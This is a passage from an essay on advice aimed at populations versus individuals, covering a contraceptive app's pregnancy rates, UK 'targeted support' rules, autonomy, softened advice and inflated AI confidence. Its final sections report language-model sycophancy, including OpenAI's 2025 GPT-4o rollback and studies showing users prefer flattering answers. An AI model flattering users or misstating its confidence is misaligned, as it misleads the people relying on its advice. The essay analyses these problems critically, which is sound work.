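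The regulator obtained the missing figures. The Swedish Medical Products Agency's *The assessment of Natural Cycles is completed* lists between 101 and 121 unwanted pregnancies a month among users in Sweden from January to June 2018, or 676 in total. That was a yearly rate of just under 7 pregnancies per 100 women, in line with the 6.9% in the documents supporting the app's European certification. Associated Press' *Swedish regulator ends investigation of birth control app* (2018) gives 7% as the share who became pregnant in half a year, which would be twice the actual rate. The agency closed its review after the company made the risk of pregnancy clearer in the app and its instructions.

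These figures imply roughly 20,000 active users. If all of them had matched the perfect-use rate, there would have been about 180 unwanted pregnancies in those six months instead of 676. A developer who counted only efficacy among perfect users would leave out most of the harm. This is a strong argument for the population view, although the comparison is rough because women who follow the method perfectly may differ from the others in age or fertility.

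A woman choosing a contraceptive is in a similar position to a new user of the exercise app. She may intend to take her temperature every morning and never have unprotected sex on a fertile day, but many of the women behind the typical-use figure presumably intended the same. Unless she has evidence about herself, such as a year of using a similar method without a lapse, 6.9% is a better estimate of her risk than 1.8%.

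Judging whether the app does good overall also requires knowing what its users would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 women take it up. Half would otherwise have used a method with a typical failure rate of 2% a year, and half a method with a rate of 13%. Over a year, they would have 75 unwanted pregnancies without the app and 69 with it. But the number rises from 10 to between 34 and 35 in the first group, while it falls from 65 to the same level in the second. Judged by the total across all users, the app does good in this invented case, although half of them would have been much better off with their old method.

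The Swedish agency did not make such a comparison, but asked whether the app performed in ordinary use as its documents had stated and whether the instructions made the risk clear. An app can pass that test even if another method would prevent more pregnancies. Under this test, a company is still responsible for more than efficacy in perfect use, because the typical-use rate includes pregnancies that occur when women don't follow the advice.

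### Suggestions designed for groups

British financial regulation now includes a form of population reasoning. Under rules in force since 6 April 2026, firms with permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can offer "targeted support", which means recommending an action or a product to a group of consumers with similar needs. The FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025) justifies the change on the grounds that only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year to May 2024, and many others can't afford it. Targeted support is less personal than full advice, but the FCA estimates that firms could offer it to at least 18 million people within a decade.

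A firm first defines a segment, such as customers who hold a large sum in cash and have no expensive debts. It then prepares a suggestion for that segment, perhaps to move some of the money into a stocks and shares ISA, a tax-free investment account. The firm must judge whether the suggestion suits the segment, but it need not assess each customer individually. It must tell customers that it designed the suggestion for a group and which characteristics define it.

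This resembles offering the easy plan, except that people who want full advice and can pay for it can still buy it. The new service therefore does not take the better option away from the committed user. She would have a complaint only if firms stopped selling full advice because the cheaper service was more profitable.

The rules also prevent firms from justifying every suggestion by its total benefit. Suppose investing would leave 950 people in a segment £400 better off each, but leave the other 50 people £2,000 worse off each because they will need the money within months to buy a home. The net gain is £280,000, and if nobody could tell the two groups apart, each person's expected gain would be £280. But a firm may not make a suggestion to a customer if it knows, or reasonably ought to know, something indicating that the suggestion may be unsuitable for her. It also may not simply assume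 a fact on which suitability depends. If plans to buy a home matter that much, the firm has to include them in its definition of the segment and find out who has them.

The FCA is strictest where a mistake would be hard to undo or the right answer depends heavily on the individual. Firms cannot use targeted support to recommend a particular annuity, a product that usually turns savings into an income for life and cannot be reversed. They also cannot use it to suggest combining several pensions, because whether that is suitable depends on the features of each pension and on what the person wants.

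Firms also must not define segments in so much detail that they are in effect considering a person's whole situation, which is the job of full advice. Eight of the organisations that responded to the consultation saw a tension between this limit and AI, which makes detailed personalisation easy. An AI system could ask about a customer's health, family and plans in a few minutes and give her a better suggestion than one meant for her whole segment, but the firm would then have to meet the more demanding rules for individual advice. The limit therefore restricts how good a reply firms can give the committed user under the lighter rules, though it also stops them from offering what looks like full advice under those rules.

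It is too early to say how much good the new service does. Thirteen firms had applied for permission by July 2026, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). The chief executive of Royal London, a pensions and investment company, says in Professional Adviser's *Royal London reports strong early take-up of targeted support proposition* (2026) that thousands of customers have used its version. He says satisfaction was high both among people who opened an ISA and among those who decided it wasn't suitable for them. A company's account of its own product is weak evidence, but if he is right, some people benefit from considering a suggestion and rejecting it, and the population formula does not count that benefit in the firm's favour.

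Firms do not have to track how individual customers fare, and several told the FCA that it would be very difficult to tell afterwards whether a customer had acted on a suggestion. They may therefore never learn the adoption rate that the formula requires. The FCA plans to review uptake within two years of March 2026, when applications opened, and may later examine whether customers end up better off.

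From 2 June 2027, firms will be able to advise a client on one specific need without assessing her entire finances, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). A customer whose needs do not fit a segment, such as one with an unusual pension, could then get a recommendation based on her own circumstances without paying for a full financial review.

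## The user's own choice, and honesty about softened advice

British firms that offer targeted support must tell customers that they designed a suggestion for a group. The developers of the exercise app could give everyone the easy plan because it produces more successes in total, and never tell Hannah, the committed user, that another plan would suit her better. Someone who accepts the arithmetic might still object that the choice should have been hers. That objection can express any of three claims about autonomy:

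1. Whether to follow advice is the user's business.
2. Users are entitled to know their options and how well each one works.
3. Nobody should steer a user by hiding the better option from her.

### What each claim supports

Ruth can ignore the easy plan as freely as the strict one, so her freedom to refuse advice does little to settle which plan to offer. Some participants in the 2020 experiment nevertheless cited this freedom to defend goal-directed advice. The freedom to refuse is a good reply to anyone who thinks the developers must get as many people running as they can, and it limits the developers' blame when a user rejects a sound plan, but it is no reason to prefer the strict plan.

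If users are entitled to know their options, the app should show both plans with their odds. Showing only the easy plan would not be enough, and neither would showing only the strict one, because Ruth would not learn that a gentler plan exists or that four in five people ignore the strict plan.

The rule against hiding the better option comes closest to supporting goal-directed advice, but which option is better depends on the user. Because the strict plan is more effective, the rule forbids the developers to offer only the easy plan and seems to let them offer only the strict one. But for the nurse who works nights and cannot manage five sessions a week, the easy plan is better, and an app that shows only the strict plan hides it from her. Unless the developers know which plan suits each user, they can follow the rule for everyone only by mentioning both.

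An adviser who hides an option can wrong someone, even if the adviser means well and the person remains free to refuse. Kim imagines a supervisor who advises a doctoral student to apply for a prestigious grant, sincerely believing it would be best for the student. Applying would make the student ineligible for another year of funding in the department, which the student has said matters for family reasons. The supervisor does not mention this, fearing that the student would then not apply. Kim calls this an abuse of advising because the supervisor deliberately withholds something the student needs to think the decision through.

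Developers who silently replace the strict plan with the easy one have a similar motive and method to the supervisor's. If Hannah never told them she was willing to run five times a week, they may have a better excuse than the supervisor, who knew what the student cared about, but they could have asked her.

### How much choice good advice needs

An adviser can respect a user's choice without listing options. One of Marina Sbisà's rules for advising is that the other person must be able to choose between several courses of action. Kim replies that people can nearly always decline what an adviser recommends, so the rule does little to distinguish advice from anything else. Kim accepts that alternatives can make advice better, but gives cases where good advice does not depend on them. A coach may remind a marathon runner to drink regularly, although both know the runner would do so anyway.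 A friend may tell a man who has lied to his wife about his salary to admit the truth. The friend would be a worse adviser if he presented further lying as a second option with its own advantages.

Kim puts more weight on reasons. An adviser who explains a recommendation treats the other person as capable of judging it and leaves her able to reject it. By that standard, an app could recommend only the strict plan, explain why, and still respect Ruth. The dishonest husband is a special case, though, because only one of his options is morally acceptable. Both exercise plans are acceptable, and the choice between them depends partly on how much Ruth values her evenings, which she knows better than the developers do.

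Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, describes advising as a kind of joint thinking. The adviser treats the other person's problem as if it were shared, but the problem and the decision remain that person's, and the reasons that count are hers. Suppose two friends take turns choosing where to have dinner, and the one whose turn it is calls the other for help. The second friend is giving advice if he talks through what they both like and leaves the choice open, but he takes over the decision if he gets bored and announces the restaurant.

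Habgood-Coote also describes a runner, Tariq, who asks a friend how to train for a marathon. She writes him a training and nutrition plan, and he decides to follow it. Then she starts ringing early in the morning to make sure he gets up, leaving meals at his house and booking him physiotherapy. This might help, but she has gone from advising him to planning with him, and he would be entitled to tell her to stop. An exercise app that sends reminders at six in the morning does something similar. Ruth invited this help if she switched the reminders on, but they intrude on her own decision if she cannot switch them off.

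Wiland thinks that advisers and the people who follow them can act together, and so would find continuing involvement less surprising. Habgood-Coote considers such cases marginal and suspects that what is called "advice" is sometimes really a command or a joint decision. They could still agree about the reminders, because people who act together can also agree on limits to what each may do.

In another of Habgood-Coote's examples, a parent tells a teenager to be home by half past ten, which is an order, and not to drink more than two beers, which is advice. The teenager can challenge the advice by asking what would be so bad about a third beer, and if he wins the argument, the parent has to withdraw it. Advice depends on reasons that exist before anyone gives it. Ruth can therefore ask why the app recommends two runs a week, and the true answer may be that most people like her do not keep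 to five. Developers who would not want to give her that answer have a reason to reconsider the recommendation, or at least their silence about why they made it.

An adviser doesn't have to recommend anything. In another example, Fred is thinking of moving away while his partner stays behind. His friend Alex only asks him questions about the relationship and ways of managing the distance. Habgood-Coote thinks Alex has advised him without giving any advice. An app could do some of this by asking Ruth which evenings she has free and why she gave up last time.

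However, people need different things from an adviser. Habgood-Coote distinguishes people who lack relevant facts from people who have the facts but face a difficult decision and want someone to think it through with them. Novices may want practice at deciding for themselves. People who don't understand a decision well enough to make it need a plain recommendation from someone they can trust. A screen showing two plans and their odds suits Ruth if she lacks facts, but it would not help a driver who has three seconds to choose a lane.

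### Showing both plans

Medicine has the most experience with letting people choose between options they cannot fully assess. In *shared decision-making*, the doctor explains the options and the evidence, the patient explains what matters to her, and they reach a decision together. The doctor may still recommend one option.

British law now requires part of this. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about the risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought that serious harm was unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and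 of any reasonable alternatives. The obstetrician had broken the rule against hiding because of how she expected patients to respond to the facts, and a designer might soften advice for the same reason.

Offering a choice doesn't necessarily reduce uptake. In *Adherence to Colorectal Cancer Screening*, Inadomi and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 997 people to a recommendation of colonoscopy, a recommendation of a stool test, or a choice between the two. Within a year, 38% of the colonoscopy group had completed their test, compared with 67% of the stool-test group and 69% of those who could choose. Offering the choice got about as many people screened as recommending the stool test alone, while still letting people choose colonoscopy if they preferred the more thorough test.

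Letting users choose might work less well for the exercise app. If all 100 users chose the plan they would actually follow, 28 would get fit, the same number as if the developers could match plans to users perfectly. But people may choose the plan they admire. Suppose four in five choose the strict plan, regardless of whether they would follow it. That is roughly the share who preferred goal-directed advice in the 2020 experiment. Of the 20 committed users, 16 choose the strict plan and 4 the easy one, which gives 14 successes. Of the 40 who would follow only the easy plan, 8 choose it, which adds 2.4 successes. The total is 16.4, slightly more than the 16 who would succeed if everyone received the strict plan, and less than the 18 if everyone received the easy one.

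The app can avoid much of that loss by letting users change their minds. Among those who would follow only the easy plan, 32 chose the strict one and never started. If the app asks them after two weeks whether they want a gentler plan, and half of them switch, it gains another 4.8 successes, for a total of 21.2. A menu shown only once, on the day users install the app and feel most determined, is therefore a poor test of letting them choose.

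Developers who offer a menu still have to decide what to recommend, because one plan has to come first on the screen and some users will take whatever is at the top. Ordering the plans by how well they work if followed favours the strict plan, while ordering them by the result developers expect for each user slightly favours the easy one. Random order avoids a systematic push in either direction, but users who can't judge the plans themselves then don't get the advice they came for. A better solution is to recommend one plan, say why, and show the other beside it.

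A long menu may also discourage people from choosing at all. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Later experiments often failed to find such an effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis found an average effect close to zero, so the number of options probably matters only in some conditions. Two exercise plans are unlikely to overwhelm anyone. An investment service with 3,000 funds has to leave most of them out, and it can do so honestly if it explains how it chose and lets customers see the rest.

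### Giving up the final say

Some people do not want to choose, and would let someone else decide if the results were good enough. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments on this trade-off between control and results, each with about 210 people. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm that could do the same job. The researchers randomly varied whether each offered a better or a worse outcome, and whether it left the final say to the participant or acted automatically.

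In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of either 3% or 21%. In the second, they had £1 of real money to invest. The third was about online dating, where the match was either 75% or 95% accurate. Participants marked their preference on a seven-point scale from the human to the algorithm. The table shows how far the average preference moved towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered the better outcome, and when it left the participant the final say.

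| Experiment | Algorithm offers better outcome | Algorithm leaves the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, imagined | 2.40 points | 0.50 points |
| Investment, £1 of real money | 2.04 points | no detectable effect |
| Dating, imagined | 1.30 points | 1.70 points |

People choosing an investment manager cared much more about the return than about control, but in dating, control mattered more than accuracy. The size of each effect depends partly on the figures the researchers picked. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, while a 95% accurate match is only somewhat better than a 75% accurate one. Losing control of £1 is also a small sacrifice. If the returns had been 9% and 10% and a pension had been at stake, control over investments might have mattered far more.

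The results count against the idea that everybody wants to make every decision. Exercise probably falls between the two subjects, because fitness is fairly easy to measure but a training plan takes up someone's evenings. But the experiments do not support hiding options, because participants saw the expected outcome and the degree of control that each decision-maker offered before they stated a preference. If a user says "just give me whatever plan is likely to work best for someone like me", she has chosen to let the developers pick, and they can respect that choice by giving her one plan, but she has not agreed to let them mislead her about how they picked it.

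### When the truth is too much to accept

Users may also reject good advice because they doubt the adviser's motives. *Paternalistic Persuasion* (Ballyk, 2024) studied whether well-meaning advisers allow for this. In its laboratory game, three plant pots stand in a row, each with a sprinkler above it, and one contains a seed. The seed is in pot 1 with a probability of 45%, pot 2 with 35% and pot 3 with 20%. A player called the Chooser earns $16 if the sprinkler that comes on is above the seed, $13 if it is one pot away and $10 if it is two pots away. Sprinkler 1 comes on unless the Chooser accepts a recommendation to switch.

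The adviser knows where the seed is and earns the same as the Chooser. But two-thirds of the recommendations come from a computer that always recommends sprinkler 3, and the Chooser cannot tell whether a recommendation came from the adviser or the computer. The computer could represent a salesman who pushes the same product on everyone, or a coach who gives every athlete the same programme.

Choosers therefore have reason to distrust a recommendation of sprinkler 3. Even if every human adviser told the truth, a Chooser would earn $12.59 on average by accepting it and $13.41 by rejecting it and staying with sprinkler 1. A recommendation of sprinkler 2 can only have come from a person, so it is worth accepting. In an average round, 70% of Choosers behaved this way.

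When the seed is in pot 3, a wary Chooser ignores an adviser who says so, and both earn $10. If the adviser recommends sprinkler 2 instead, the Chooser accepts and both earn $13. The best strategy is to tell the truth about pots 1 and 2 but recommend the smaller change when the larger one is right. Ballyk tested whether advisers would find this strategy over 20 rounds, with feedback after each round on how the Chooser would have responded. In a final round, advisers could specify a recommendation for each way the Chooser might behave. The table shows what the 67 advisers did.

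| Round | Recommended the smaller change | Told the full truth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 63% |
| Twentieth | 45% | 46% |
| Final round, in response to a wary Chooser | 78% | 3% |

Twenty rounds of experience helped advisers less than one round in which they had to consider what a wary Chooser would do. In a second experiment, with 65 advisers, Ballyk occasionally asked them to predict the most common response before they made their recommendations. The share recommending the smaller change rose from 32% in the first round to 68%. Advisers who predicted correctly were about 45 percentage points more likely to recommend it.

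Ballyk concludes that the advisers who told the full truth were making a mistake. They gave the advice that would be best if people had to follow it, and failed to focus on the case where people could refuse. She rejects the explanation that they simply disliked lying. Advisers who objected to lying on principle should have told the truth in response to every possible Chooser, but only 6% did so in the final round.

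This is good evidence about those advisers, but it does not show that refusing to shade advice is always a mistake, because several features of the game made shading unusually innocent. For example, advisers could only name a sprinkler, so they could not say "the seed is in pot 3, and I am a person, not the computer", which would have been both honest and useful. The developers of an app can explain their reasons, publish their results and say who pays them. These measures directly address the suspicion of users who reject the strict plan because they think the company is selling something.

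Recommending sprinkler 2 also probably doesn't deceive a Chooser who understands the game. If advisers use the best strategy, the recommendation means that the seed is in pot 2 or pot 3, with a 36% chance of pot 3. The Chooser learns that she should move at least that far. Ruth has no similar way to interpret her app's recommendations. If it suggests two runs a week, she may reasonably take that as the developers' view of the best plan for getting fit, rather than the largest change they thought she would accept.

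Shading also hurts people who trust the adviser. A Chooser who would have accepted sprinkler 3 earns $13 instead of $16 when the adviser shades, and this $3 loss equals a wary Chooser's gain. Shading therefore does better on average only when fewer than half of Choosers would accept the full change. The committed user has the same complaint, and it still stands even if softening the advice raises the total benefit. The adviser in the game cannot tell trusting Choosers from wary ones, but an app can offer the small change and mention the larger one.

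Players met new partners at random each round, so no adviser could build or lose a reputation. But an app advises the same people for months. If Ruth discovers that it recommended less than its developers thought best, she has a reason to discount its later advice, which worsens the wariness that made softening seem necessary.

### Disclosed and undisclosed softening

The app could recommend the easy plan and disclose the softening by adding, "A stricter plan works better, but few people keep to it." Without that sentence, the softening is undisclosed, even if everything else on the screen is true.

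The extra sentence gives Hannah the information she needs to object and ask for the strict plan. Each committed user who does this gains half a success on average. Disclosure can also do harm, because someone who would have followed the easy plan may now feel obliged to attempt the strict one and end up following neither. Each such user loses 0.3 of a success. If 10 of the 20 committed users switch, they add 5 successes, and the sentence does more good than harm unless at least 17 of the other followers also switch. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, but the developers could measure them by showing the sentence to half of their new users.

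"Few people keep to it" describes other users, but Ruth may read it as a prediction about her and lose heart. It is less discouraging and more informative to tell her that of every 100 people offered the strict plan, 20 follow it, and it works for 16 of those 20. The developers should add that people who chose to follow it may have been fitter to begin with. If missing sessions on the strict plan can cause injuries, they should say that too, because the risk of injury is a better reason to start gently than doubts about her willpower.

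All advice leaves things out, but undisclosed softening differs from ordinary omission if it is meant to keep users from choosing the stricter plan. A running app does not mention rowing, and a doctor does not describe every drug, but these omissions are not meant to prevent anyone from choosing rowing or another drug. The obstetrician in the Montgomery case withheld information because she expected patients to act on it. Developers can ask whether they left out the strict plan for lack of space or because some users would have chosen it.

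Advisers may also have good reasons to withhold an option. A diet app need not show a 600-calorie plan to someone with a history of anorexia, and a plan that injures people who follow only part of it may not be better for anyone likely to miss sessions. In those cases the adviser is not hiding a better option. If the user asks whether faster methods exist, the app can say so and explain why it does not recommend them.

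### Overstated confidence and withheld results

Advisers can influence whether people follow a recommendation by sounding more or less sure of it. An AI model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its record, so that it is right about 75% of the time when it reports 75% confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people take account of AI advice, then worked out how to alter the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In tests with hundreds of participants on four tasks involving images, text and tables, showing more confidence than the model's record justified improved people's final judgements, as measured by their accuracy and confidence.

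Inflating a model's reported confidence can help because people often give good advice too little weight. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time by herself, and a model is right 75% of the time. If she ignores the model when it reports 75% confidence but follows it when it reports 90%, displaying 90% makes her right more often. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that designers should improve the person and the model together, rather than the model alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reached a similar conclusion about partly followed advice, but they changed the algorithm's recommendations, whereas inflating confidence changes the information people get about its reliability.

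Recommending two runs a week is not false, even if five would be better, but telling Ruth that a plan works for 90% of people when it works for 75% is. It is also a clearer violation of her entitlement to know the odds than leaving a plan out. The false number harms a user who believes it, because she may set aside good evidence of her own, such as a physiotherapist's warning, when the true figure would have led her to question the plan.

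The easy plan works just as well after the developers explain why they chose it, provided that people still follow it, but inflated confidence works only while people believe the number. If the developers disclose that the app adds 15 points to every figure, a sensible user will subtract them. A designer who wants people to give the model more weight could instead show them its true record beside their own, or tell them that most people rely on it too little. Finding out whether that would work as well would take another experiment, because the original one compared confidence displays, not explanations.

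Withholding results is a subtler method. Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, consider a planner who wants to learn whether a treatment works, but many people refuse to try it. People arrive one at a time with their own beliefs about the treatment. The planner sees how earlier people fared, but each new person sees only a recommendation. The planner usually recommends whatever the earlier results favour, but occasionally recommends the treatment just to gather more evidence.

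The person cannot tell whether a recommendation is based on good results or is experimental. Suppose following one based on good results gains her 10 points on average, and following an experimental one loses her 2. She does better by following every recommendation as long as more than one in six is based on good results. The planner can therefore get sceptical people to try the treatment if it experiments rarely enough. In the simulations, this usually limited it to experimenting on fewer than one person in a hundred.

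In a note on ethics, Ngo and colleagues write that restricting information about a treatment's history in order to change someone's behaviour "may be manipulative or deceptive" and may restrict that person's autonomy. They add that experimental recommendations can expose an individual to risk for the benefit of others. They still say the benefits may outweigh the harms in some settings, and they leave that judgement to study designers and policymakers.

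The model is less troubling than it sounds because everyone knows the planner's rule for making recommendations, and the planner withholds only the earlier results. An app could be similarly open by telling all its users that it sometimes suggests a plan to learn how well the plan works, so that each user could decide whether to accept recommendations on those terms. But this is still less than users are entitled to if they should know the odds, and it would be hard to defend for a treatment with serious risks.

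### Advice trained on approval

Advice can become softer without anyone deciding to soften it. Developers commonly train language models using people's ratings of the models' answers. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This produces good advice only if people rate good advice highly.

Ruth rates a training plan when she reads it, weeks before she could know whether it works. Suppose users give the easy plan an average of 4.5 stars and the strict plan 3.5, because the strict one is unwelcome. An algorithm trained on those ratings will favour the easy plan for everyone, including Hannah. The developers may not notice this change, in which case they cannot disclose it.

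Users' approval of advice is also a worse guide than whether they follow it. Advice designed to be followed at least gets people to do something that helps. The answer that pleases Ruth most may be that she is already doing wonderfully and should listen to her body. She could give that answer five stars without exercising at all, and it would probably do less good than either plan.

Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and the models trained to predict their ratings sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

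In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model far too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Small trials with users had looked positive. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, and it went ahead. Users' approval can mislead a company as well as the users themselves, since the same preference that distorted the training also made the trials look good.

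More recent experiments suggest that users would not correct the problem by switching to another model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to leave some sycophancy in place.

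Developers can reduce the pressure by changing what they measure. An exercise app could ask for a rating after eight weeks, or give more weight to whether people can run for half an hour than to whether they liked the plan. Later ratings are biased too, because people who gave up may have deleted the app and will not answer. The developers would have to count the plan as having failed for these people, or at least find out what happened to a sample of them.

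OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, now gives a prominent place to honesty and the user's own choice. The company reorganised the document in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026), the guidance now rests on five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency. The foundation of the guidance is faithfulness to what people intend, and a person's instructions are normally the clearest evidence of what that person values.

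When Ruth asks for the plan most likely to work if she sticks to it, these values fairly clearly rule out silently giving her the easy plan, which would disregard her instruction and mislead her about the result. If she asks only for help getting fit and mentions that she hates early mornings, they allow the model to recommend the easy plan first. A policy is not evidence of how a model behaves, but researchers could test this part of it by giving a model two requests that differ only in whether the user says she hopes two runs a week will be enough. The recommendation may reasonably change, because her preference is a fact about her, but the model's account of how well each plan works should stay the same.
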